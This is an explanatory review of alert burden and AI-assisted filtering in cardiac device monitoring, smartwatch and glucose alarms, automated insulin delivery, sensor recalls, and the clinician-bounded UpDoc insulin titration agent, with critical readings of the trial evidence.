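Estimates of the staff time each alert takes differ by a factor of about ten. Most studies take their figure from *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*, for which observers timed clinic staff at work. Staff spent 11.3 minutes on a loop-recorder alert that needed no action and 17.3 minutes on one that did. Bawa and colleagues give what they call a rough estimate of one or two minutes for a dismissed transmission and three to six for a forwarded one.

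Both figures could be right, because a specialist technician who reads device data all day will work faster than clinic staff who have to log in, find the patient's record, ask a colleague and write a note. Anyone who converts a count of alerts into staff hours has to choose one of these figures, and that choice can affect the estimate more than how well the software performs.

### Alerts from smartwatches

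A smartwatch shines light into the skin and detects the pulse from the reflected light. It can flag an irregular pulse, and some models can record a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Most wearers have no known heart disease, and no clinic has agreed to read their results.

The Apple Heart Study tested the pulse notification in a very large group of volunteers. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reports that notifications were uncommon, but more than half of the people who received one contacted a healthcare provider, and over a third were advised to have further tests. The study sent notified participants an ECG patch to wear, and only a minority of the returned patches showed atrial fibrillation. The other notifications weren't necessarily false, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and the patch recorded a later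 period than the one that triggered the notification.

Doctors at the Mayo Clinic looked at patients who came in after an Apple Watch had detected an abnormal pulse. El-Medany and colleagues report that most had diagnostic tests, but only a minority had a heart condition that called for action. These patients had chosen to seek care, so the result can't be applied to everyone who gets an alert, but it does describe the people a clinic has to see.

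Even a good detector would produce this pattern when prevalence is low. El-Medany and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which smartwatch ECGs had 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity for atrial fibrillation. If 1% of the people taking a recording were in atrial fibrillation at that moment, about one positive result in eight would be true. Duncker, Ding and colleagues (2021) report in *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring* that software could not classify up to 33% of ECGs from wearables because of interference, so a person has to read them.

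False alerts may also affect how patients feel. In one study that El-Medany and colleagues review, people who had received a false smartwatch alert for atrial fibrillation rated their physical wellbeing lower and were less confident about managing their chronic symptoms. In another, patients with known atrial fibrillation who used wearables checked their symptoms and rhythm more often, worried more about treatment and contacted clinicians more. Neither study proves that the device caused these differences, because anxious people may be more likely to buy one and check it.

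A simulation of people aged 65 and over, also cited in *From wrist to heart*, estimated that screening with wearables would prevent 20 to 23 strokes per 100,000 people per year but cause 20 to 44 additional major bleeds, because more people would take anticoagulants. Despite the bleeds, the simulation showed a net health benefit from screening, measured as length of life weighted by its quality.

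### How an AI filter works

The most widely studied filter is AccuRhythm AI, made by Medtronic for its own loop recorders. It works in five steps.

1. The recorder applies its built-in rules. If the heartbeat looks irregular enough, or seems to stop for long enough, it saves a short ECG as an episode.
2. The episode travels to Medtronic's servers.
3. Bypass rules protect certain episodes from being hidden. They cover episodes that coincide with symptoms, atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour, pauses in patients who rarely have them, and devices with certain settings.
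4. A neural network examines the ECGs of the other atrial fibrillation and pause episodes. Medtronic trained it on more than a million ECGs that experts had labelled, and it sorts each episode into "false" or "true or uncertain".
5. The software hides the false episodes from the clinic and shows the rest.

Designers can choose whether to hide episodes that software labels as likely false. Biotronik's SmartECG also labels episodes that look false but leaves them in the clinician's view. In their letter *Silencing the Monitor That Cried Wolf*, Reddy, Danford and Kutty (2025) object that showing flagged false alerts would lose most of the time saved. It would certainly lose some, but a clinician can read a labelled list faster than an unlabelled one and can still catch a labelling mistake.

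Hiding an alert is a decision about a patient's care, and AccuRhythm AI makes it with no human review.

Other systems use the patient's history to judge how important an alert is. Rosier and colleagues built one that combined alerts from implanted devices with clinical records. For example, atrial fibrillation matters more in a patient who isn't taking an anticoagulant. This kind of system can set aside a true alert about a problem that is already known, which a network trained only to recognise false ECG alerts cannot do.

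### What the filters have achieved

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,109 patients whose Medtronic recorder had the filter with 13,211 patients who had other recorders. Octagos reviewed the data for all 140 clinics. Patients with the filter generated 3.5 alerts a year that needed no action, compared with 8.7 for the others. The paper reports a 58.5% reduction.

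Part of that difference comes from the hardware, because Boston Scientific's recorders sent 13.2 such alerts per patient a year and raised the comparison group's average. The reduction was about 50% when compared with Medtronic's own recorders without the filter. Even that comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because the patients were not randomised, the filtered device was a newer model, and the analysis did not adjust for age or for the reason the patient had a recorder.

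The study's best-known result is a saving of 559 staff hours a year for a clinic with 600 patients. Katapadi and colleagues calculated this by multiplying 2,968 fewer alerts by 11.3 minutes each, and did not measure the hours. Bawa and colleagues gave a time of one or two minutes for a dismissed transmission, which would reduce the saving to between 49 and 99 hours. In the clinics studied, Octagos technicians removed these alerts before clinicians saw them, so Octagos would have gained much of the saving.

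Katapadi and colleagues did not count missed events. They relied on earlier validation tests, in which the filter removed 88.2% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and kept 99.2% of true ones. For pauses, it removed 97.4% of false alerts and kept all the true ones. Medtronic paid the article's open-access fee and employs two of the co-authors, and two others own shares in Octagos.

The Scottish study is a better test in one respect, because Alexander and colleagues compared the same patients before and after the hospitals switched on Medtronic's filter. Alerts reaching clinicians fell from 4,261 to 2,509, or 41%. But the filter hid only 1,007 alerts. Without it, clinicians would have received 3,516, which is still 17% fewer than before, so something else also reduced the total.

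A shorter follow-up may explain this. The paper describes 12 months of monitoring on each side of a switch-on date of 25 May 2025, but it was published on 22 April 2026. If the switch-on date is correct, the second period cannot have lasted 12 months. The filter hid 29% of alerts, which is half the reduction that Katapadi and colleagues report. This percentage is the more reliable figure because it does not depend on the length of the period. At one of the four sites, the number of alerts that clinicians saw rose. The study did not check whether any patient came to harm, and its estimate of about four staff hours saved per week again uses timings taken from elsewhere.

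Rosier and colleagues reported a larger effect, an 84% cut in notifications, which Antoun and colleagues cite. The test covered 1,783 alerts for atrial fibrillation lasting more than five minutes, in 60 patients. It also checked for the more dangerous error, rating an alert as less important than it was, and found none among the 34 alerts the system misclassified. That is encouraging, but with only 60 patients, the test could by chance have missed a problem affecting one patient in twenty. Rosier has since become affiliated with Implicity, which sells monitoring software, and is a co-author of *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (2024), a study of an AI filter on which several Implicity staff worked.

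In another 2025 paper, Bawa and colleagues proposed a triage system in which software labels each transmission "safe", "caution" or "critical". People review the caution and critical transmissions, while the software handles the safe ones alone and can send the patient a reassuring message. Antoun and colleagues describe the reduction in workload as projected and do not report how many serious events the software labelled safe. Two of the paper's co-authors are the Octagos shareholders who also worked on the Katapadi study. The three labels are different from the three urgency levels in the 2023 count, which human technicians assigned.

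Clinics can also cut alerts without AI. In the European study of one loop recorder, reprogramming a device reduced its alerts by a median of 78%. Staff presumably reprogrammed the devices that sent the most alerts, some of which would have sent fewer anyway, so the figure overstates the effect. Still, where a few patients' devices send nearly all the alerts, adjusting those devices is an obvious first step.

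### The true alerts that a filter hides

A filter that removes false alerts will also remove some true ones. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* summarises studies of several companies' filters for loop recorders. These filters cut false alerts by 41.6% to 72.6% and kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true atrial fibrillation episodes.

Suppose a group of clinics receives 10,000 atrial fibrillation alerts, of which 1,000 are true. A filter that performs as Medtronic's did in validation would hide 7,938 false alerts and 8 true ones. Clinicians would then see 2,054 alerts, 48% of them true, up from 10%. If the filter kept only 95.6% of true alerts, it would hide 44 true alerts instead of 8.

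Eight missed alerts is a small number, and clinicians would probably miss more if they had to read all 10,000. The harm depends on whose alerts they are. A patient with frequent atrial fibrillation will trigger another alert soon, so the clinic may lose only a few days, but for a patient with one brief episode a year, the missed alert may have been the only chance to detect it. The errors may also cluster. If one person's ECG has an unusual shape, the network could hide all of that person's episodes. Measuring sensitivity per patient would reveal this problem, which a per-episode figure can conceal.

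Clinicians get no feedback on hidden alerts. If a patient has a stroke a year after an alert was hidden, nobody has a reason to connect the two. Checking a random sample of hidden alerts would help, and Octagos already has a specialist recheck up to 15% of transmissions at random. But in the example above, a specialist checking 15% would read about 1,200 hidden alerts to find one of the eight true ones. Neither study that used Octagos data published the error rate from these checks, though it would be one of the few direct measures of what filtering misses.

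After Helsinki University Hospital switched off alerts that it judged clinically irrelevant, staff examined the alerts and alert settings of patients who had died (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025, *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring*). They also tracked how often scheduled transmissions contained something that needed action, which could reveal problems that had not triggered an alert. Any clinic that uses an AI filter could do the same.

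Some events never reach the filter because the patient's device is disconnected. In the Scottish study, 104 of the 445 patients were disconnected from remote monitoring at some point. A clinic that gets used to fewer alerts could easily mistake the lack of alerts from a disconnected device for a sign that the patient is healthy.

### Volume, repetition and ignored alerts

Fewer alerts should leave clinicians more attentive to the ones that remain, but according to Reddy and colleagues, nobody has tested this for loop recorders. They call for a prospective study of whether reviewers classify recordings more accurately once a filter has removed the false alerts.

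The closest evidence comes from electronic health records, where software warns prescribers about allergies and drug interactions and reminds them about overdue care. Clinicians override many of these alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared two possible explanations. Clinicians might have too much work to consider each alert properly, or they might have become desensitised after learning that the alerts rarely contain anything new.

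Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, particularly when more of the alerts were repeats for the same patient. Total workload had no clear effect, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. Repetition looks like a better target than volume, because removing a repeated alert loses little information. Clinicians are also often right to override a repeat, since a doctor who has already considered a drug interaction doesn't need to consider it again at every renewal.

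These findings may not fully apply to heart devices, because a prescribing alert interrupts a doctor who is doing something else, while a device alert waits in a queue for someone whose job is to read it. But the stroke patients' recorders raised 93% of their atrial fibrillation alarms after the diagnosis, and a filter that hides only false ECGs would have kept most of those alarms. A system with access to the patient's diagnosis and treatment could group them into a summary and interrupt someone only when something changes. The need for such grouping will grow if several agents monitor one patient and each reports the same event.

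Repeating a message doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. *Device-detected atrial fibrillation in a large remote-monitored cohort* describes a service in which software processed alerts quickly and repeatedly prompted clinicians to consider anticoagulants. Among 1,704 patients who had an episode of six hours or more and at least a moderate estimated risk of stroke, 31% were still not taking an anticoagulant after a year. Some surely had good reasons, such as a high risk of bleeding. The others still needed a treatment decision, even though their atrial fibrillation had been detected.

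## Glucose alarms and automated insulin delivery

Trained staff read the alerts at a heart clinic, but most glucose alerts go to the patient, who may be at work, driving or asleep, and who often has to act sooner. Someone who has taken too much insulin can become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness within hours. Too little insulin usually causes harm more slowly, but in type 1 diabetes, where the body makes almost no insulin, it can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or so.

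Automated insulin delivery takes over much of the dosing, but it adds its own alarms and works only as well as its sensor.

### What sets off an alarm

A low or high alarm sounds when glucose crosses a limit the user has chosen. A predicted-low alarm sounds earlier, when the trend points to a low, giving the user time to eat. Rate alarms report a fast rise or fall. A signal-loss alarm means readings have stopped arriving, and other alarms warn of an expired sensor or a weak battery. Users can switch most of these off. On the Medtronic and Dexcom systems that *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes, the only alarm users cannot switch off is the urgent low alarm, which sounds at 55 mg/dL.

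Alarms for very low glucose matter most, and they can be the least accurate. *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* compares one sensor's alerts with laboratory blood tests. The sensor gave 42 alerts at a limit of 54 mg/dL, and a blood test within 15 minutes confirmed only five of them. At 70 mg/dL, 92 of 167 alerts were true, as were 903 of 1,023 alerts for glucose above 250 mg/dL.

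Some of the "false" alerts at 54 may have come when glucose was 60, and a patient would want to eat then too. The missed lows are more worrying, because the sensor gave an alert on seven of the 17 occasions when blood glucose was below 54. These counts are small and come from a single product, but very low glucose is rare, so false alerts easily outnumber true ones, as in the imaginary clinic.

The sensor also measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lagged behind blood glucose by about five minutes in that test. Sleeping on the sensor can lower the glucose around its tip and set off a false alarm.

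### Thresholds and delays

Changing a glucose alarm's threshold to reduce false alarms makes it miss more events, and vice versa. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies of children and their families, reports that some clinicians recommend very low and very high limits to keep needless alarms few, while others set the low alarm fairly high to catch more lows early.

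Some evidence supports setting the low-glucose alarm higher. *Alarm settings of continuous glucose monitoring systems* reports that, among 95 people with type 1 diabetes, those who set the alarm at 73 mg/dL or above spent less than half as much time with low glucose as those who set it lower. But the study compared people at a single point in time, and those who choose an earlier warning may be more careful in general.

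Giza and colleagues give 75 mg/dL as the best low alarm limit for keeping time below range under 1%, and 170 mg/dL as the best high limit for keeping time above range under 5%. An alarm set at 170 would sound after many ordinary meals, because 170 is inside the target range. Giza and colleagues suggest that new users start with wide limits and tighten them as their control improves.

A delay can reduce the number of alarms without changing the threshold. High glucose rarely needs a response within minutes, and Giza and colleagues cite studies in which delaying the high alarm led to fewer lows, because users stopped taking extra insulin they did not need. They also describe a simulation by Scheinker and colleagues, using data from 493 young people, in which alarms for a tighter glucose range would have sounded 22% to 41% more often than alarms for the usual range. Requiring three consecutive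 readings on each side of the threshold reduced the increase. With a reading every five minutes, three readings take 10 to 15 minutes, which is harmless for a high but could be too long for an urgent low.

### How patients and families respond

More automation has not meant fewer alarms. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at a Los Angeles health system. Of those using automated insulin delivery, 49% reported alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of those using only a continuous glucose monitor. The automated insulin delivery users were also more likely to say they often or always ignored alarms (36% compared with 20%).

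One reason is that the pump and the sensor have separate alarms. A single fall in glucose can set off alarms on the pump, the phone and a smartwatch, and the user has to dismiss each one. Ancker and colleagues linked this kind of repetition to ignored alerts in primary care.

The survey can't show that pumps cause the extra alarms. Only 18% of the people invited replied, respondents reported from memory, and people with less stable glucose may be more likely to get a pump. Among pump users in automated mode, 60% found the alarms often or always helpful.

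Patients can err by ignoring an alarm or by reacting to it too strongly. About a third of respondents said they often or always overcorrected low glucose. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes how a pump can make this worse. If the patient eats when a predicted-low alarm sounds, glucose can climb too high because the pump has already stopped the insulin. An alarm that also showed what the pump had done might prevent some overcorrection.

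At night, alarms can also disturb the family. In one survey that Giza and colleagues review, 73% of parents said that diabetes technology woke them, and over half of those woke at least four times a week. In another study, parents woke to only 37% of alarms, and patients with low glucose responded to 29%. An adult's alarm may wake a partner but not the wearer. Automated insulin delivery does not clearly improve sleep. In *Closed-Loop Therapy and Sleep in Young People*, a randomised trial with 97 participants, sleep did not differ significantly between those who received automated delivery at diagnosis and those on standard care.

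Some people cope by turning alarms off. Giza and colleagues describe users who keep only the low-glucose alarm on at night and children who silence their devices at school to avoid attention. In one survey, about a quarter of parents said they did not respond to repeated alarms.

Others stop using the device. In one study, half of former CGM users blamed too many alarms. Giza and colleagues report that between 12% and 62% of users stopped, depending on the study, and treat this as an indirect measure of alert fatigue. The 62% figure is a poor measure of alert fatigue. It comes from 26 young people, many of whom gave up a pump's automatic mode because of sensor problems, and alarms were only one of those problems.

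### How a pump sets its own dose

Every few minutes, automated insulin delivery software uses the latest glucose reading and the recent trend to predict where glucose is heading. It also accounts for insulin from earlier doses that is still working, because rapid-acting insulin works for several hours. Otherwise, the pump would keep treating a high that it had already treated, and glucose would later fall too low.

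The following example is simplified and its numbers are invented. A patient's glucose is steady at 200 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40. The correction is

(200 − 120) ÷ 40 = 2 units.

If 1.2 units of insulin from earlier doses are still active, the pump needs to add only 0.8. It would give this in small amounts and recalculate after each reading, so it could withhold the rest if glucose fell suddenly.

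The review *Closed-loop therapy* explains that Insulet's Omnipod 5 uses CGM readings every five minutes to predict glucose over the next 60 minutes, then delivers tiny doses of insulin as needed. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses a controller that responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, the 780G's software includes adaptive insulin limits.

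Most of these systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to tell the pump about meals, because insulin under the skin acts too slowly to catch up with food. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, young people using Omnipod 5 started a median of 4.7 doses a day themselves. The software delivers the rest of the insulin without needing the user's approval. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G*, which includes 26,099 real-world users over 15, the software initiated about 59% of the day's insulin.

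Beta Bionics' iLet leaves even fewer decisions to people. According to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, the user enters their body weight, chooses one of three glucose targets and describes each meal only by its size relative to their usual meal. The software determines every dose. If the sensor stops sending readings, the user can enter finger-prick results for a limited time. After that a countdown appears, dosing stops, and the user has to switch to another treatment.

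FDA rules for this class of software allow the controller to use only sensors and pumps that meet the agency's requirements for this purpose. The controller must also handle lost connections and out-of-bounds data safely, and record its commands, alarms and malfunctions. An investigator can use these records to find out why a pump gave a dose, which is harder when a patient has injected by hand and kept no notes.

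### Trial results in type 2 diabetes

Automated insulin delivery began as a treatment for type 1 diabetes. *Closed-loop therapy* cites a randomised trial of Omnipod 5 in adults in which time in range was 61% with the system and 44% in the control group. Trials in type 2 diabetes came later, and only one of the large ones had a control group.

*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), by Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, tested Tandem's Control-IQ+ system in 319 people who used insulin. Tandem ran the trial, which lasted 13 weeks. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with the system and by 0.3 points in the control group, a difference of about 0.6. HCPLive (2025) reports one episode of severe low glucose in the automated group, which resolved after the patient took carbohydrates. *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing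 hypoglycemic events* (2025), a summary from the American College of Physicians, cites a commentary that called the system safe and effective but warned that users would need to be attentive and able to solve problems.

The Insulet study behind the first clearance for type 2 diabetes had 289 participants and no control group, so the FDA could compare their glucose only with their own earlier levels. The FDA found no serious adverse events related to the technology. HCPLive's *twiist AID System Improves HbA1c, Time in Range* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, but with 305 participants, and reports that HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.4% and time in range rose from 45% to 66%.

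A similar trial, also without a control group, tested Sequel Med Tech's twiist system in 307 adults at 30 American sites. HCPLive reports that 93% of them completed 13 weeks. HbA1c fell by 0.7 points from an average of 8.1%, and time in range rose from 57% to 73%, nearly four more hours a day. Nobody had severe low glucose. There were 14 serious adverse events and one case of ketoacidosis, none of which the investigators attributed to the device. As of the June 2026 report, the FDA had cleared twiist only for type 1 diabetes.

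As in the non-randomised heart failure studies, some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. Subtracting the 0.3-point improvement in Tandem's control group would leave about 0.4 points for twiist, although the two trials enrolled different people. In the twiist study, people who started with the highest HbA1c improved most. This may be a real effect, or their starting values may have been unusually high and would have fallen without treatment. The randomised trial makes a real effect likely, but the single-arm studies can't show how large it is.

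The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards recommend automated insulin delivery over injections for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Insulet is testing a version that doesn't require users to announce meals or clinicians to choose settings, which would remove the clinician's last routine role in dosing. MedTech Dive reports that in a trial with 24 people, time in range was 24% higher with this system than with injections.

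None of these trials says much about rare failures. The twiist study, for example, amounts to about 75 patient-years of use.

### A sensor that read falsely low

On 24 November 2025 Abbott wrote to customers about some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that could show glucose lower than it really was, a problem it had found through internal testing. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the company traced the problem to a single production line and that about three million affected sensors had gone to the United States. Roughly half had probably already expired or been used.

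By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. On 4 February the agency announced that it had classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

Nobody has shown that the sensor caused each reported injury. Some patients would have fallen ill anyway, while others harmed by a bad reading may never have suspected the sensor. Most of the early reports came from outside the United States. Fox Business' *7 deaths linked to faulty blood glucose monitors* reports that 57 of the severe events, and none of the deaths, occurred in the country. That is about two severe events for every 100,000 affected sensors distributed there, a rate far too low for a 13-week trial with 300 people to detect.

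Suppose a patient's true glucose is 250 mg/dL but the sensor shows 60. The low alarm sounds, so the patient eats something sugary, and glucose rises further. The display still shows a low value, so the patient eats again and skips the next insulin dose. The high alarm stays silent because it relies on the same reading. After hours or days of this, the patient could develop ketoacidosis. The FDA's notice lists both mistakes, eating too much carbohydrate and skipping or delaying insulin.

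A pump would make the equivalent mistake. In the earlier example, a true value of 250 requires (250 − 120) ÷ 40 = 3.25 units, less any insulin still active. A reading of 60 requires none, so the pump would suspend insulin and keep it suspended at every recalculation. This follows from how the control loop works. The FDA's notice does not describe such a case, but some people do use these sensors with a connected pump.

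Software could limit how long it suspends insulin before it asks for a finger-prick test, though that would add another alarm. A cap on the maximum dose would not help, because the pump is giving too little insulin, and a check for impossible values would not catch a reading of 60, which is possible. Any other agents following the same patient would receive the same false value.

The patient is the remaining safeguard, and the FDA advises using a blood glucose meter when sensor readings don't match symptoms or expectations. Thirst and frequent urination alongside a low reading should raise suspicion, and a patient who trusts the display anyway shows automation bias. But the manufacturer intends these sensors to replace routine finger-prick tests, so many users get a second measurement only if they decide to take one and still have the skill and supplies to do it.

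A falsely high reading causes the opposite error faster. In its summary of iLet, the FDA warns against using the pump with hydroxyurea, a drug for some cancers and blood disorders, which can raise sensor readings above the true value. The pump could then deliver too much insulin, and the low-glucose alarm might not sound as glucose fell.

### Alarms that did not sound

An alarm can fail even when the glucose reading is correct. In June 2025 Dexcom recalled handheld receivers for its G6, G7, ONE and ONE+ sensors because their speakers might not sound when glucose was dangerously high or low. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* reports at least 56 injuries and no deaths. The injuries included seizures and loss of consciousness, according to Fierce Biotech's *Dexcom replaces hand-held CGM receivers after missed audio alerts*. MedTech Dive (2025) reported that the recall covered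 more than 700,000 receivers worldwide and that a manufacturing problem caused the fault.

The receivers still vibrated and showed the warning on screen, and the majority of Dexcom's customers, who used its phone app, were unaffected. Dexcom put the reported failure rate at 0.015%, according to MedTech Dive. That is probably an undercount, because someone who sleeps through a silent alarm and wakes up well has no reason to complain. The company had received 112 complaints and 56 reports of injury, which suggests that many people noticed the silent speaker only after it had hurt them.

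Software errors can also suppress a warning. In a separate recall, the FDA described a design error that prevented a "Sensor Failed" alert when a sensor's transmitter broke down. Users could go for long periods without readings or glucose alarms and not know it. The manufacturer corrected the error with a software update, and no injuries were reported.

Dexcom asked customers to test the receiver's speaker every time they charged the device, and warned that a speaker that passed could still fail later. Running the phone app alongside the receiver would provide a second alarm, but the user would have to silence both devices after every false low-glucose alarm.

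## UpDoc: insulin changes within a clinician's plan

An insulin pump recalculates the dose every few minutes, but people who inject insulin need someone to tell them when to change it. Many people with type 2 diabetes begin with basal insulin, a long-acting kind usually injected once a day. According to *Type 2 Diabetes*, a review for family doctors, the dose can change every two or three days until glucose reaches its target. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues point out in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023) that the dose usually changes only at clinic visits, three to six months apart.

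UpDoc's founders want to close that gap with their app, which uses a language model for the conversation and a deterministic rule for dosing. Steptoe reports that the FDA cleared the app in December 2025. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance the following June and called the app the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model.

### What the clinician sets and what the agent may do

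According to the FDA summary, UpDoc has a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application that both connect to. The cloud application contains a Conversation Service for talking to the patient and a Clinical Service. Patients report their glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by speaking or typing, but a Bluetooth meter or a CGM can send the glucose readings instead. The cloud application calculates the dose from the clinician's plan, and the phone app tells the patient how much to inject.

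UpDoc supports more than a dozen insulin products. The clinician's plan includes the doses, glucose targets and adjustment rule, as well as safety protocols for non-emergency cases of low glucose, high glucose and related symptoms. The agent is not allowed to pick its own rule or exceed the maximum dose, and it is not for people with type 1 diabetes.

Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and a primary care doctor, stresses these limits in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*. But his examples of what such an agent can do include starting and stopping drugs and arranging follow-up tests, though the FDA's clearance covers only insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes.

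Vakili also says that doctors at the health systems now deploying UpDoc still double-check it. That is sensible for a new product, but he does not say how many dose changes they check. If they check all of them, UpDoc is for now closer to an agent that proposes doses than one that changes them, and it saves doctors less time.

### Two weeks of titration

UpDoc's clinicians can choose among adjustment rules. A common one appears in the American Diabetes Association's *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024). The patient starts at 10 units a day and adds 2 units every three days until fasting glucose, measured before breakfast, reaches the target without any lows. After a low, someone looks for the cause. If there is no clear cause, the dose drops by 10% to 20%. (The association is also an investor in UpDoc, as is the insulin maker Eli Lilly.)

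This example applies that rule to an invented patient. Her clinician has set a fasting glucose target of 80 to 130 mg/dL, measured as the average of three mornings, and has told the software to refer her to the clinic if she has two lows in a week. She takes her first 10 units at bedtime on day 1.

| Mornings | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Average | Next bedtime dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 2–4 | 196, 188, 189 | 191 | 12 units |
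| Days 5–7 | 181, 172, 175 | 176 | 14 units |
| Days 8–10 | 168, 162, 66 | 132 | 12 units |
| Days 11–12 | 121, 62 | – | Clinician decides |

On day 10 the average is still above 130, so a rule that used only the average would raise the dose to 16 units. The low reading has to override that increase. The agent tells her to eat something sugary and test again, then asks whether she skipped a meal, drank alcohol or exercised more than usual. She did none of these. A 10% to 20% cut from 14 units is 1.4 to 2.8 units, so the dose goes down by 2 units.

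The second low, on day 12, stops the automatic changes. A nurse phones the patient and learns that on day 9 another doctor prescribed glipizide, a tablet that makes the pancreas release more insulin. The clinician stops the glipizide, keeps the insulin at 12 units and restarts the titration. If the software had applied the rule again, it would have cut the insulin to about 10 units and the patient would have stayed on glipizide. She injects at bedtime, so the clinic has most of a day to find the cause before her next dose.

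*Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* describes an app, tested at Singapore General Hospital, that used a different rule. It added 4 units when the three-day average was above 180 and 2 units when it was between 126 and 180, and it subtracted 4 units after a reading below 72. With the same readings, this patient would have gone from 10 units to 14, then 16, then back to 12, though in reality the higher doses would have changed her readings. The app stopped self-titration at 0.6 units per kilogram of body weight, or 48 units for someone who weighs 80 kg.

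A maximum dose protects against errors, and it also prompts a clinician to ask whether more insulin is the right treatment. A rule that can change only the insulin dose leaves out other treatments. For example, the American Diabetes Association's *Insulin Intensification in Type 2 Diabetes* (2024) suggests adding a GLP-1 drug, a different class of diabetes medicine, if HbA1c is still too high on basal insulin.

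### The Stanford trial

UpDoc's founders first tested this approach at Stanford with an earlier system. Nayak and colleagues programmed an Amazon smart speaker to talk with the patient for two minutes each day. The patient reported the morning's glucose and recent insulin use, and the speaker replied with the next dose. The software followed fixed rules and did not use a large language model. As with UpDoc, the patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the adjustment rule beforehand.

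The researchers screened 330 people at four primary care clinics, and 32 adults with type 2 diabetes entered the trial. Half, chosen at random, used the speaker to adjust their insulin for eight weeks. The other half had usual care, with an online log and a speaker that only reminded them to fill in the log.

| Over eight weeks | Speaker group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the fasting glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
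| Median time to reach it | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Mild episodes of low glucose | 11 | 10 |

Nobody in either group had severe low glucose. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician about 1.3 times on average, so the speaker group got far more dose changes without more visits. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the result was "not particularly mysterious", and he is probably right, because more frequent dose changes would explain most of it.

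The size of the benefit is much less certain. A third of the difference in fasting glucose came from the usual-care group getting worse, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect. The confidence interval for the difference in the share of patients reaching the goal runs from 21 to 91 percentage points. The analysis left out seven of the 39 people randomised, who never finished enrolling.

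The trial also found that the speaker group took 83% of their insulin doses and the usual-care group 50%. But the researchers could not tell whether a gap in the log meant a missed injection or a missed entry. Incomplete logs could also have hidden some episodes of low blood sugar in the usual-care group, which would make the speaker look less safe than it was.

The eight-week trial was too short to judge HbA1c. It also didn't compare the speaker with an ordinary app that used the same dosing rule, so it can't show whether talking to the software helped. It does give a first idea of how much work comes back to clinicians, who had to adjust the plan for 4 of the 16 speaker users, mostly by changing the target or the maximum dose. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 such patients would make about 30 adjustments a week. That is manageable, but the estimate rests on very few people.

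### The d-Nav trial

The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin titration system made by Hygieia. The d-Nav trial was larger and longer than UpDoc's. Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management in patients*, enrolled 181 people with type 2 diabetes at three American centres. All were already using insulin and had an HbA1c between 7.5% and 11%. Half received a handheld device that measured their glucose and used patterns in the readings to calculate the next dose. Both groups had support from health professionals.

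After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 1.0 percentage point with d-Nav and 0.3 points without it. Both groups averaged 0.29 low-glucose events a month. This is good evidence that software can adjust insulin between visits and improve glucose control without causing more lows, at least in patients like those enrolled. The trial excluded the patients a wrong dose could harm most: people who had had more than two severe lows in the past year and people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease.

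medwireNews' *d-Nav system helps people with type 2 diabetes optimize insulin doses* (2019) adds several details. The device changed the dose about once a week, and roughly one change in six or seven was a reduction. The average daily dose rose by about 60% with d-Nav, from 0.77 to 1.24 units per kilogram, and barely changed in the other group. Patients using d-Nav also gained more weight, 2.3% compared with 0.7%. The therapeutic inertia in the comparison group is striking, because staff were in touch with those patients seven times in six months and still hardly raised their insulin.

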